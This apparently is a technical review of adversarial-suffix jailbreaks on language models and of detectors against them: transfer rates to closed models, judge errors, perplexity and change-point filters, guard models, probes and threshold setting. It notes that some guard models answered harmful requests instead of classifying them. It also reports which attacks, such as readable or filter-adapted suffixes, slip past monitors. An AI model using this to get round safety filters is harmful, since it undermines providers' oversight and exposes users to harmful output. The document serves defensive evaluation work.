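The models that supply the training suffixes seem to matter a lot. AmpleGCG-Plus rose from 1% to 22% on GPT-4o when its training suffixes came from more models, and SALSA learned from suffixes found on three model families. SALSA's improvement on its own training data is less certain, because the 95% intervals for the last two rows (24% to 42% and 36% to 55%) overlap, and a simple test of the 13-point difference gives a p-value of about 0.06.

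Kumar and colleagues tested AmpleGCG-Plus with 200 suffixes on each of 50 requests. They report that it worked on 96% of requests for GPT-3.5-Turbo, 12% for GPT-4, 24% for GPT-4o-mini and 18% for GPT-4o. The GPT-4o figure is nine of the 50 requests, so it is compatible with Rajput and Subramanyam's 22%. AdvPrompter's readable suffixes worked on 4% of requests for each of the two GPT-4o models.

Searched suffixes show a similar drop from older to newer closed models. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), a study that combines attacks and defences, GCG succeeded on 99% of requests on GPT-3.5, 15% on GPT-4o and 2% on Claude Sonnet 4 with the full query budget. With a single attempt, the rates were 98%, 13% and 1%. Claude Sonnet 4 was less resistant to another attack in the same comparison, which reached 44%.

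*Breadth Beats Depth* (Xiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher transfer to a Gemini 2.5 Flash model. Strings optimised on Llama-2-7B-Chat had success rates of 42% to 57% on the Gemini model and 5% to 27% on Gemma-7B, an older open model from Google. These results are weak evidence about suffixes. The test prompts contain an extra instruction besides the optimised string, and Xiao and colleagues don't test that instruction alone. They also call the Gemini model Flash-Lite in the text and Flash in the results table, and the standard deviations in an appendix table are described in its caption as placeholders.

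Comparing targets is more informative, because every target received the same extra instruction. The string from one improved version of GCG worked on 93% of requests to Mistral-7B but 7% of requests to Gemma-7B. A success rate on one model is therefore a poor predictor of the rate on another, even among open models of similar size.

The same is true when the attacker can search on the target. *AnchorRep* (2026), which proposes a defence against transferred suffixes, reports that 500-step GCG searches succeeded on 77% of requests on Mistral but only 5% on Llama-3-8B. Yet Llama-3-8B may be a good source of suffixes for other models. *Snare* (2026), another defence paper, found that suffixes from Llama-3-8B transferred better to models with other architectures than those from any other source it tested.

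*Snare* also found almost no transfer in either direction between a base model and a version adapted with LoRA, a form of further training that adds a small number of new weights. An ordinary update may not make old suffixes useless in the same way, because the adapted versions were the paper's own defended models, trained specifically to disrupt suffix searches.

More computation on the source model doesn't necessarily make suffixes transfer better. In Ehghaghi and colleagues' transfer test on Qwen3-8B, the success rate rose over the first few search steps and then levelled off at 15%, although GCG reached 52% or more on the source model. They conclude that the quality of the suffix and the robustness of the target limit the success rate, but a search longer than ten steps might have changed the result.

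GPT-5, the newest large closed model in these studies, was tested with prompt injection, which hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) found that GCG strings placed around the hidden instruction succeeded in 24% of attempts on Qwen3-4B, but strings found on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5. An attack that used another model to rewrite the instruction in fluent language succeeded in about 5% of attempts on GPT-5. Because the agent's task differs from answering a harmful request, these rates don't show how often suffixes would get GPT-5 to answer one.

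### When the judge is wrong

All the success rates for harmful requests depend on a judge. Rajput and Subramanyam checked their judge by asking four researchers to rate 40 answers from Mistral-7B, 20 for each generator, that it had marked as successes. The average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, were as follows.

| | AmpleGCG-Plus | SALSA |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the request | 3.62 | 4.62 |
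| Harmfulness | 3.79 | 4.26 |
| Fluency | 3.65 | 4.26 |

Both generators had a success rate of 100% on this model, so the judge's verdicts did not separate them, but the raters' scores did. Rajput and Subramanyam say that a considerable share of AmpleGCG-Plus's successes were only loosely related to the request or contained little usable detail. They describe the gap as widest on harmfulness, but their averages differ most on relevance. Twenty answers per generator is a small sample, and the raters saw none that the judge had rejected, so the exercise could not detect harmful answers the judge missed.

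Two judges can also disagree about the same attack. On MaliciousInstruct, a set of 100 requests about matters such as fraud and sabotage, SALSA's success rate was 85% with one judge and 97% with another. Kumar and colleagues found that the original AmpleGCG's success rate at a budget of 100 fell from 93% to 81% when a second judge had to agree. AmpleGCG-Plus's rate fell from 96% to 90%, so its lead grew from three points to nine.

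A large sampling budget makes judge errors worse, because one wrong verdict is enough to count a request as a success. Suppose that no suffix works at all, but the judge mistakes one harmless answer in 200 for a harmful one. If the errors are independent, the measured attack success rate after 100 attempts is

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ = 39%.

That is not far from SALSA's 45% on GPT-4o, but such errors probably don't explain SALSA's result. With the same judge, target and budget, the ordinary AmpleGCG-Plus scored 1%, so the judge must very rarely mistake a plain refusal for a harmful answer. Vague or garbled answers are harder to classify, and SALSA's suffixes may have produced more of them.

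A person can check this quickly by reading, for each request, one answer the judge marked as successful. For SALSA on GPT-4o, that means reading 45 answers instead of up to 10,000, which takes about 23 minutes at 30 seconds per answer. If an answer turns out to be harmless, the person reads the next one marked as successful for that request. This removes false successes but doesn't find harmful answers the judge marked as failures.

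Some tests don't need a judge. Hofer and colleagues used software that checks whether the agent carried out the attacker's instruction, such as sending an email. There is no equally simple test for whether a written answer is harmful.

### Missing controls and old targets

A success rate should also be compared with the rate for the same requests without a suffix. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) excludes requests that a model already answers without one. Rajput and Subramanyam report no such control. They found a 100% success rate on three newer open models, Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-Small-24B and Olmo-3.1-32B, and conclude that recent safety training doesn't by itself defeat the attack. That may be right, but if the models would have answered many of the requests anyway, the 100% rate overstates the suffixes' effect.

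The control needs as many tries as the attack. Many systems choose their words partly at random, so a model that refuses a request once may answer it on one of 100 tries. A fair comparison would send the plain request 100 times, and perhaps also 100 times with random strings attached, to see whether the generated suffixes work better than random text.

Even results on the same model can differ widely. For a GCG suffix on GPT-3.5, Kumar and colleagues report 12%, Xiao and colleagues 43%, Zou and colleagues 47% and *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* 98%. The studies used different requests, source models and judges, and GPT-3.5 changed over time. A provider can't learn much from a single published percentage unless these details match its own situation.

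Most of the evidence also concerns old models. Llama-2 dates from 2023, and the version of GPT-4o that Kumar and colleagues tested dates from May 2024. The newest targets in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, are lighter models. None of these papers reports testing generated suffixes on a flagship model released in 2026. The drop in success rates from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 suggests that existing suffixes would rarely work on such a model, but AmpleGCG-Plus's jump from 1% to 22% shows that a different training set can change the result considerably.

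A provider can run the missing test on its own model. Trying 100 suffixes on each of 100 requests requires 10,000 replies, which would cost about $10 at the price assumed earlier. A control without suffixes would cost about another $10.

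## Testing detectors on suffixes

Detectors include perplexity filters, guard models, and a newer method that tracks how the model's uncertainty changes along the prompt. Published scores for the three are hard to compare because researchers tested them on different attacks and harmless prompts.

### Perplexity filters

Perplexity averages over all the tokens of a prompt, so a long request can hide a short suffix. In the earlier example, 20 random-looking tokens, each with a probability of 1 in 5,000, raised the perplexity of a 30-token request to about 180. If the same tokens follow a 300-token request of the same kind, they make up only a sixteenth of the prompt, and the perplexity is about 28. A filter with a limit of 100 would stop the shorter prompt but miss the longer one.

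A windowed filter computes perplexity over short stretches of a prompt and uses the highest value. With windows of ten tokens, the suffix scores 5,000 in both prompts. However, an equally improbable stretch of a legitimate prompt, such as a long web address, scores just as high.

Two groups tested these filters on GCG suffixes in 2023. *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (Alon and Kamfonas, 2023) used GPT-2, a small early OpenAI model, to score 1,407 prompts with suffixes. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000, and all were above 200 except some in which the search had left its starting text unchanged. However, some of the roughly 175,000 ordinary prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. Code, mathematics, misspellings and languages other than English produced high scores, and many of the highest came from very short prompts.

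Prompts with adversarial suffixes are fairly long, so Alon and Kamfonas trained a classifier on two features, perplexity and length in tokens. It flagged 355 of the 359 genuine suffix prompts in the test set. Their reported overall score implies at most one false alarm among about 26,000 ordinary prompts. The classifier missed all 23 hand-written jailbreaks, which read like normal text.

The near-perfect result applies to suffixes from one method run on one model, and the training data included similar suffixes. It also depends on odd-looking harmless prompts being short, but live traffic includes long pasted logs and tables. Alon and Kamfonas say that data closer to real use would be better.

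In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues compared plain and windowed perplexity filters. They set each limit at the highest perplexity of any AdvBench request without a suffix, so that none of these harmful requests would trigger the filter on its own. Both filters then caught nearly every GCG prompt. The table shows how many ordinary instructions they flagged with each model used to compute perplexity.

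| Model | Whole prompt | Ten-token windows |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Instruct | 2.7% | 3.9% |
| ChatGLM | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| Guanaco | 5.7% | 16.2% |
| MPT-Chat | 7.6% | 7.1% |
| Vicuna | 11.1% | 14.8% |
| Average | 6.3% | 8.9% |

Jain and colleagues thought this was far too many prompts to block, but that the filter could still help to choose prompts for further checks or to identify malicious users. Their limits may be stricter than necessary. AdvBench requests are short, plain English sentences, so a limit set just high enough to let them through allows little that is unusual.

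Google researchers raise the same concern in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), noting that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity. They add that a language model computes token probabilities anyway, so a provider that reuses them may need no extra computation to measure perplexity.

### Counting token pairs

A perplexity filter doesn't need a neural network. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, built one by counting pairs of neighbouring tokens in a trillion tokens of web pages, books, code and forum posts. The probability of token *b* after token *a* is

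p(*b* | *a*) = (times *b* follows *a*) / (times *a* occurs),

with one added to each pair count so that an unseen pair doesn't get a probability of zero. The filter computes the perplexity of every run of eight tokens and blocks the prompt if any run scores above 38,276. At that limit, 99.9% of real text passes. (Boreiko and colleagues call this the true positive rate, a term that in most detection papers means the share of attacks caught.)

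They then applied the filter to successful attacks on ten open models. The table gives average success rates calculated from each model's results, because the paper's printed average for filtered GCG, 9%, is ten times too high.

| Attack | What it produces | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | Random-looking suffix inside a template | 89.3% | 0% |
| GCG | Random-looking suffix | 28.5% | 0.9% |
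| AutoDAN | Readable text before the request | 22.7% | 16.7% |
| BEAST | Readable suffix | 10.4% | 9.1% |
| PAIR | Rewritten request | 13.5% | 13.4% |

The filter stops nearly every attack with a random-looking suffix, but only about one in eight successful BEAST attacks. None of these attacks was designed to evade the filter. When Boreiko and colleagues adapted them to do so, the random search still succeeded on 82% of requests. A stricter limit considerably reduced the adapted attack's success rate, which on Llama-2-7B fell from 62% at the usual limit to about 25% when only 95% of real text could pass. That limit would also block about one ordinary prompt in 20.

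The filter would block more harmless requests in some languages than in English. Boreiko and colleagues translated 300 harmful requests, without suffixes, into 12 languages. The filter rejected 0.3% of the English originals, 29% of the German versions, 38% of the French, 52% of the Polish and 69% of the Finnish, but at most 1% of the Russian, Japanese, Korean and Chinese ones. Boreiko and colleagues describe the rates as relatively low for most of the grammatically simpler languages, but a provider with French customers would probably find 38% too high, since the filter is likely to reject harmless requests in French at least as often.

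Another approach is to classify each token. A single improbable token is common, so Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information*, also take neighbouring tokens into account. This makes the detector more likely to flag unbroken runs than isolated tokens, so it should flag 20 improbable tokens in a row but not a rare surname. They display the results as a heat map over the prompt, so a reviewer can see which part triggered the alarm.

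All of these methods work less well on readable suffixes. If each of the 20 suffix tokens in the earlier example had a probability of 1 in 40 instead of 1 in 5,000, the 30-token request and its suffix together would have a perplexity of about 26, and no window would score above 40. Many harmless prompts score higher, so a limit low enough to catch this suffix would also block much ordinary traffic.

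### Following the model's uncertainty

Alshaalan and Rodrigues designed a detector for this problem and presented it at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. It uses entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token before reading it:

*H*ₜ = −Σ p(*v* | earlier tokens) log p(*v* | earlier tokens),

summed over every token *v* in the vocabulary. If four continuations are equally likely, the entropy is log 4, or 1.4. If 1,000 are equally likely, it is 6.9. Alshaalan and Rodrigues found that entropies in plain requests, harmless or harmful, resemble those in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions. A suffix often raises the entropy for many tokens in a row, even when its overall perplexity looks normal.

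The detector first takes the median entropy over the system prompt, *m*, and a measure of spread, *s*. The spread is 1.4826 times the median distance from *m*, which makes it comparable to a standard deviation. Each token of the user's message then gets a standardised score,

*Z*ₜ = (*H*ₜ − *m*) / *s*,

and the detector keeps a running total that can't fall below zero:

*W*ₜ = max(0, *W*ₜ₋₁ + *Z*ₜ − *k*).

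The detector raises an alarm when the total *W*, known as a CUSUM (cumulative sum), reaches a threshold *h*. A lasting increase accumulates in *W*, but a brief spike soon fades from it. The constant *k* makes the detector less sensitive, and the main results use *k* = 0.

Suppose *m* is 2 and *s* is 1. Four tokens of an ordinary request with entropies of 2.5, 1.2, 3.1 and 1.4 take the total to 0.5, 0, 1.1 and 0.5. If a suffix follows in which every token has an entropy of 4.5, each one adds 2.5 to the total. With a threshold of 43.9, which Alshaalan and Rodrigues use in their plots for Llama-2-7B, the detector raises the alarm at the suffix's eighteenth token. It estimates that the suffix begins just after the total was last zero, which here is the third token of the message, two tokens too early.

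The method needs no training and adds very little computation. It does need token probabilities, which a provider has for its own model but an app developer who receives only text lacks.

### Results on prompts with matched perplexity

The benchmark has 1,012 attack prompts: 312 from AdvPrompter, 200 each from GCG, AutoDAN and AutoDAN-HGA, and 100 from BEAST. (The AutoDAN here writes readable suffixes. Boreiko and colleagues tested a different method with the same name, which is related to AutoDAN-HGA.) Alshaalan and Rodrigues chose 1,012 harmless prompts to match the readable attacks in perplexity, so a filter couldn't succeed just by blocking unusual text. Half of the harmless prompts came from a multilingual set of questions and half from a set of instructions.

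They report two scores. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged prompts that really are attacks, with the detection rate:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate).

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt, so 0.5 is no better than chance. F1 has no fixed value that marks chance performance. On a set that is half attacks, a detector that flags every prompt has a precision of 0.5, a detection rate of 1 and an F1 of 0.67.

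| Model | Plain perplexity, AUROC | Best windowed filter, F1 / AUROC | Change-point detector, F1 / AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.46 | 0.74 / 0.77 | 0.82 / 0.88 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.49 | 0.74 / 0.78 | 0.80 / 0.87 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.50 | 0.77 / 0.85 | 0.77 / 0.82 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.51 | 0.77 / 0.84 | 0.80 / 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.51 | 0.83 / 0.91 | 0.85 / 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.50 | 0.80 / 0.85 | 0.85 / 0.91 |

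Plain perplexity does no better than chance because of how Alshaalan and Rodrigues picked the harmless prompts. The windowed filter is a more meaningful comparison, and they gave it an advantage by choosing the best of five window lengths for each model. The change-point detector still clearly outperforms it on both Llama models and the larger Qwen model, but not on Vicuna-7B.

The change-point detector's lead doesn't seem to come from using entropy. When Alshaalan and Rodrigues replaced entropy in the running total with each token's negative log probability, the quantity behind perplexity, F1 on Llama-2-7B rose from 0.82 to 0.87. They kept entropy because the system prompt provides a natural baseline for it. The results depend on *k*. With *k* = 0.5, the detector did worse than the windowed filter on both Vicuna models, while *k* = −0.5 improved its F1 on all six models.

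F1 also doesn't show how many harmless prompts a detector flags. On Llama-2-7B, 80% of the change-point detector's alarms were inside suffixes and 20% were on harmless prompts. Together with an F1 of 0.82, this implies that it caught about 84% of attacks and flagged about 22% of harmless prompts. By the same calculation, the best windowed filter caught a similar share of attacks but flagged about 42% of harmless prompts.

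Alshaalan and Rodrigues report the rates directly for a smaller set of 724 attacks and nearly 800 harmless prompts. The change-point detector caught 84% of attacks with a false positive rate of 29%, and the windowed filter caught 82% with a rate of 37%. They then chose harmless prompts with about three times the perplexity of the readable attacks and set new thresholds. The change-point detector's false positive rate fell to 18% with the same detection rate, while the windowed filter flagged nearly everything. That favours the change-point detector where harmless traffic is unusual, but no provider could block 18% of harmless prompts.

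### Attack families the detector has not met

In an appendix, Alshaalan and Rodrigues left out one attack family at a time, set the threshold on the other families and the harmless prompts, and tested it on the family they had left out. With *k* = 0 and each of the five families left out in turn, the average F1 was 0.47 for the change-point detector and 0.48 for the best windowed filter.

Most of the fall in F1 from about 0.8 could come from the changed mix of prompts. A single family has only 100 to 312 attack prompts, so false alarms weigh more heavily in F1. If the test kept all 1,012 harmless prompts, a detector that still caught 84% of attacks and flagged 22% of harmless prompts would have an F1 of 0.57 on a family of 200 attacks, with 168 hits, 32 misses and 223 false alarms. AUROC, which doesn't depend on the mix, was close to 0.9 for both methods with *k* = −0.5.

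It is more serious that the change-point detector lost its lead over the windowed filter. The paper's conclusion says the results on unseen families follow the same trend as the main ones, but this is true only with *k* = −0.5, where the change-point detector scored 0.51 and the windowed filter 0.48. The windowed filter did have an advantage, since it again used the best window length in each case, but these results still don't show that the change-point detector is better at detecting unfamiliar suffixes.

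### Using the detector as a gate

A lightweight detector could decide which prompts a slower guard model needs to check. Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested this on 17,297 prompts, of which 724 had adversarial suffixes. If the detector's change-point score was below a threshold, the system treated the prompt as harmless without calling the guard.

With the limit that gave the best F1, this avoided 22.3% of calls to Llama Guard 1 and 16.7% of calls to Llama Guard 2. Another limit avoided 42.2% and 33.8%, with nearly the same F1. For Llama Guard 1, 42.2% is 7,301 calls, or about 67 minutes of computing at 0.55 seconds per call. The detection rate fell from 85% to 82%, so about 20 more attacks got through.

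More importantly, the test included only attacks with suffixes, while live traffic also includes plain harmful requests and hand-written jailbreaks. Alshaalan and Rodrigues report that plain harmful requests have much the same entropies as harmless ones, so the gate would let many of them skip the guard model. Using the detector only to add checks would be safer, though it wouldn't reduce calls to the guard model.

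### How guard models compare

Without the gate, the two versions of Llama Guard performed as follows on the same 17,297 prompts. The false positive rates are calculated from the precision and the number of prompts.

| Guard model | Detection rate | Precision | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1 | 85% | 77% | About 1.1% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 67% | 81% | About 0.7% |

Llama Guard 1 caught about as many suffix prompts as the change-point detector did in the smaller test, with far fewer false alarms (1% compared with 18%). The harmless prompts in the two tests were not identical, but the gap is too large for that to matter much. Some of the GCG suffixes were optimised against Llama Guard, which probably lowered its detection rate. That may be why Xin and colleagues found a higher rate, 93%, with AdvPrompter suffixes.

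Both versions of Llama Guard are old. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) provides a broader comparison of newer models, testing ten open guard models on 935 prompts they should refuse and 510 they should allow. Most of the prompts they should refuse are jailbreaks collected from public sources, so the results bear only indirectly on suffixes.

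Qwen3Guard-8B, from Alibaba, classified 85.3% of prompts correctly, followed by WildGuard-7B with 82.8% and Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B with 81.0%. Refusing every prompt would have been correct for 65% of them. The three LlamaGuard models allowed 97% to 99% of the harmless prompts but caught only 4.5% to 21.8% of the harmful ones.

That is far from the 85% and 93% in the suffix tests, probably because the prompts differ. A suffix leaves the harmful request readable, but a collected jailbreak may consist mostly of role-play instructions, and a guard model that looks for harmful topics may find none. A provider therefore can't assume that a guard model that detects one kind of attack well will also detect the other.

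Young also wrote 145 new prompts, mostly harmful requests framed as business or research tasks. Qwen3Guard's accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on these, while Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's fell by only 6.5 points. Young suspects that some models had seen the public prompts in training, but the new prompts may instead be harder. The two explanations are hard to separate without sets of equal difficulty. A small drop doesn't show that a model is accurate, since a model that did equally badly on both sets would have no drop.

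Two of the guard models, including Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, sometimes answered the harmful request instead of classifying it. A test has to count these replies as failures, and a live system must never show them to the user.

### Building a fair test

The harmless prompts in a test can affect a detector's score as much as the detector does. Alshaalan and Rodrigues' detector had an F1 of 0.82 on one dataset and 0.98 on another released by a different research group. A provider should include the kinds of harmless prompt that have caused false alarms before: code, web addresses, mathematics, very short messages and every language its customers use. To test guard models, it also needs harmless questions about sensitive subjects. Young lists XSTest and OR-Bench as public test sets for excessive refusal.

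A test of a detector should report the false positive rate for each group separately, because a low overall rate can hide a high rate in a small group. If 95% of a provider's traffic is in English and 5% in French, Boreiko and colleagues' filter would block about 2% of the traffic overall, but more than a third of the French.

Testing the same requests with and without the attack also helps. *DecipherGuard* (2025) applied ten kinds of jailbreak to 1,879 unsafe prompts and ran four existing filters on both the originals and the 18,790 altered versions. The filters were less effective on the altered versions, and because the underlying requests were the same, the attacks must have caused the drop. A test of suffix detectors can also attach the suffixes to harmless requests. A perplexity filter should then flag any request with a suffix, while a guard model should flag the harmful requests with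 or without one. If a guard model flags harmless requests only when they have a suffix, it has learned to recognise strange text and may miss harmful requests with readable suffixes.

The attacks should come from several generators, including at least one whose suffixes read like ordinary prose. A combined score depends on how many suffixes come from each generator. A filter that catches 99% of random-looking suffixes and 10% of readable ones scores 90% if readable suffixes make up a tenth of the test and 55% if they make up half. Reporting a separate score for each generator avoids this problem.

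At least one generator should be new to the detector. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) applies this principle to datasets of prompt attacks by training a classifier on all but one, testing it on the one left out, and repeating this for each dataset. A held-out generator test does the same with generators. The tester must also leave the new generator out when choosing the threshold, as Alshaalan and Rodrigues did with their attack families. Harmful requests need the same separation, because otherwise a trained classifier can recognise a request from its training data and appear to have recognised the suffix.

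The tester should then compare detectors at the same false positive rate. To do this, the tester sets each detector's threshold on one group of harmless prompts, for instance so that it flags 1% of them, and checks the threshold on another group. In Alshaalan and Rodrigues' test, Llama Guard gave only a verdict, with no threshold to adjust, so the tester would measure its false positive rate first and set the other detectors to match. Unlike F1, detection rates compared this way don't change with the share of attacks in the test, although that share matters a great deal in live traffic.

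Measuring a false-alarm rate as low as 1% requires many harmless prompts. Ten false alarms in 1,000 prompts give a 95% confidence interval of 0.5% to 1.8%, while 100 in 10,000 narrow it to between 0.8% and 1.2%. Fewer attack prompts are enough to estimate the detection rate. If a filter catches 180 of 200 suffix prompts, each with a different request, the interval is roughly 85% to 94%.

Finally, the test should record which suffixes would have worked without the filter. Alon and Kamfonas counted every suffix prompt as an attack, whether or not it succeeded. That makes sense for finding malicious users, but it can mislead a provider about how well the filter prevents harm. For each request, about seven of 100 AmpleGCG-Plus suffixes worked on Llama-2-7B-Chat. A filter that caught only the other 93 would have a 93% detection rate without stopping any of the successful attacks.

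Even a filter that catches working and useless suffixes equally often gives less protection against a batch than its detection rate suggests. If each suffix works 5% of the time and the filter catches 95% of them, one attempt succeeds with a probability of 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. Over 100 independent attempts, the attack success rate is

1 − 0.9975¹⁰⁰ = 22%.

If a filter detects 99% of suffixes and attempts are independent, 5% of requests tried with a batch of suffixes will get at least one harmful answer. Real attempts are not independent, because a filter that misses one suffix is likely to miss others like it. A provider can measure the actual rate by sending whole batches through the filter and the model together and counting the requests that get at least one harmful answer.

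## Setting a filter for live traffic

A filter that looks good on a benchmark can be unusable on live traffic. Attacks often make up half of a test set but only a tiny share of what users send. The smaller that share, the more false alarms there are for each real attack, even if the filter's detection rate and false positive rate stay the same.

### A billion requests a day

Suppose a provider handles a billion requests a day and one in a million is an attack, so 1,000 attacks arrive daily. A filter with a detection rate of 90% flags 900 of them. With a false positive rate of 1%, it also flags about ten million legitimate prompts. The precision is therefore

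900 / (900 + 10,000,000) = 0.009%,

or one attack in about 11,000 alarms. On a test set that was half attacks, the same filter would have a precision of 98.9%.

Write π for the share of requests that are attacks, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false positive rate. Then

precision = π*d* / (π*d* + (1 − π)*f*).

As long as false alarms far outnumber detected attacks, cutting *f* to a tenth raises precision about tenfold.

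| False positive rate | False alarms per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000,000 | 0.009% |
| 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 0.09% |
| 0.01% | 100,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.001% | 10,000 | 8.3% |
| 0.0001% | 1,000 | 47% |

A better detection rate helps much less. At a false positive rate of 0.01%, catching all 1,000 attacks instead of 900 would raise precision only from 0.89% to 0.99%.

The share of attacks can also change suddenly. If the 100,000 prompts from the earlier cost example all arrive on one day and the filter catches 90% of them, precision at a false positive rate of 0.01% rises from 0.9% to 48%, and the number of alarms nearly doubles. At a false positive rate of 1%, the same batch raises the number of alarms by less than 1%, an increase that ordinary variation in traffic could easily hide.

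### What to do with a flagged prompt

The number of false alarms a provider can accept depends on what happens after a prompt is flagged. If the filter blocks the prompt, each false alarm leaves a user without an answer. Someone who sends 20 requests a day would have one wrongly blocked every five days at a false positive rate of 1%, and one every 500 days at 0.01%. These are averages, and people whose work resembles the forbidden subject will be blocked more often.

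A closer check only makes the user wait briefly, so a much less reliable flag can trigger it. But people can't do most of these checks. At 30 seconds per prompt, ten million alarms a day would take 83,000 hours to read each day. Even 100,000 alarms a day would keep about 100 people busy full-time.

Logging flagged prompts leaves the most room for false positives, because the user notices nothing. It doesn't stop a harmful answer, but reviewers can later use the records to combine flags by account. The logs still take up storage and reduce users' privacy, which is harder to justify if most of the stored prompts are harmless.

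A provider can use one detector with a different threshold for each action. For example, it might log prompts that score above 0.5, check those above 0.8 and block those above 0.99.

To choose a threshold, a provider has to decide how bad a missed attack is compared with a false alarm. For probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) gives the false positive rate on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of the share of attacks missed. If one request in a million is an attack, this weighting makes one missed attack as bad as 100,000 false alarms. That may be reasonable for a serious cyberattack, but it is hard to justify for a request to write an insult.

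Anthropic's researchers instead capped false positives and then looked for the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks. One of the caps described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) was at most 0.5 percentage points of extra false positives on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

### Why a 1% threshold may not give 1%

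A threshold that flags 1% of a tester's harmless prompts will flag 1% of legitimate live prompts only if the two sets resemble each other.

In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested how well thresholds set on curated prompts work on real users' prompts. They ran four detectors that use a model's internal signals, and a windowed perplexity filter, on each of four open models. They set the thresholds on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, aiming for a false positive rate of 5%. On real users' prompts from ToxicChat, the rate ranged across models from 11.6% to 27.2% for one detector, MTK, and from 12.2% to 17.4% for windowed perplexity.

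Even with only 200 prompts, chance would rarely push the false positive rate above about 9%. Thresholds set on equally small samples of real users' prompts gave MTK lower rates, so the main cause was the kind of prompt.

When Tehabsim and colleagues reset the thresholds using real users' prompts, the false positive rate came close to 5%, but the detectors caught fewer attacks. With the original thresholds, MTK's average detection rate across twelve kinds of jailbreak on Llama-2-7B was 96.5%, with a false positive rate of about 24%. The new thresholds lowered its average detection rate to 57.0%.

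Anthropic's experience is another reason to set thresholds using prompts from real users. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set the thresholds of two classifier systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. The systems refused 0.073% and 0.038% of Anthropic's own traffic.

Measuring very low false positive rates takes far more test prompts. At a rate of 0.01%, a set of 1,000 harmless prompts would produce a false alarm only about one time in ten. Even a set of 30,000 with no alarms would show only that the rate is below 0.01%, with 95% confidence. Live traffic has enough prompts, but they aren't labeled. In the example with a billion requests, 99% of the alarms at a rate of 0.01% are false, so the share of traffic that the filter flags is a good estimate of the false positive rate. A large batch of attacks would make this estimate unreliable.

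The threshold may also need resetting whenever the provider updates the model. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports that ordinary updates shifted the false positive rate at a fixed threshold, while AUROC, which measures only ranking, barely changed. Resetting the threshold on stored or new harmless prompts brought the average false positive rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. Corrections estimated from live traffic were less reliable because deliberate manipulation or a change in the number of attacks could distort them.

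### Cheap checks before expensive ones

A cascade runs a cheap check on every request and an expensive one only on those the cheap check flags. If the cheap check costs *c*₁ per request, the expensive one costs *c*₂ and a share *e* of requests goes on to the expensive check, then

average cost per request = *c*₁ + *e* × *c*₂.

In the example with a billion requests, suppose the first check flags 99% of attacks and 5% of legitimate prompts. It then sends 990 attacks and 50 million legitimate prompts to the second check. If the second check flags 900 of those attacks and 0.2% of those legitimate prompts, the cascade has a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.01%. The second check processes only a twentieth of the traffic, but a 0.2% false positive rate is harder to achieve on these prompts than on ordinary legitimate traffic, because they are the legitimate prompts that look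 most like attacks.

The second check can't recover an attack that the first one missed, so the first check needs a low threshold and has to cover every kind of attack. That rules out the change-point detector, which lets through many harmful requests that have no suffix.

Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade in which the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. By the formula, the cascade uses 1/3 + 0.1 = 0.43 times as much compute as running the second classifier on everything. The first classifier accounts for more than three-quarters of that, so the easiest way to reduce the total was to use less compute at the first stage, which they did with a probe.

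### Probes that read the model's activations

When a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations, that the next layer uses. A probe is a small classifier trained on these numbers. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

probability of harm = σ(*w* · *x* + *b*).

Here *x* is the list of activations, *w* the weights and *b* a constant. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

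The model computes its activations anyway, so the probe adds very little work. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a linear probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, would take about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many. However, only someone who runs the model has access to its activations, as with token probabilities.

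A probe used as the first check takes almost no compute. Anthropic's probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second check, so the formula gives 0.055, about an eighth of the earlier cascade's 0.43. Cunningham and colleagues report the same eightfold saving. They also found that a probe's scores and a classifier's differed more than the scores of two classifiers did. The final system therefore uses a weighted average of the probe's and classifier's scores for the exchanges it checks twice.

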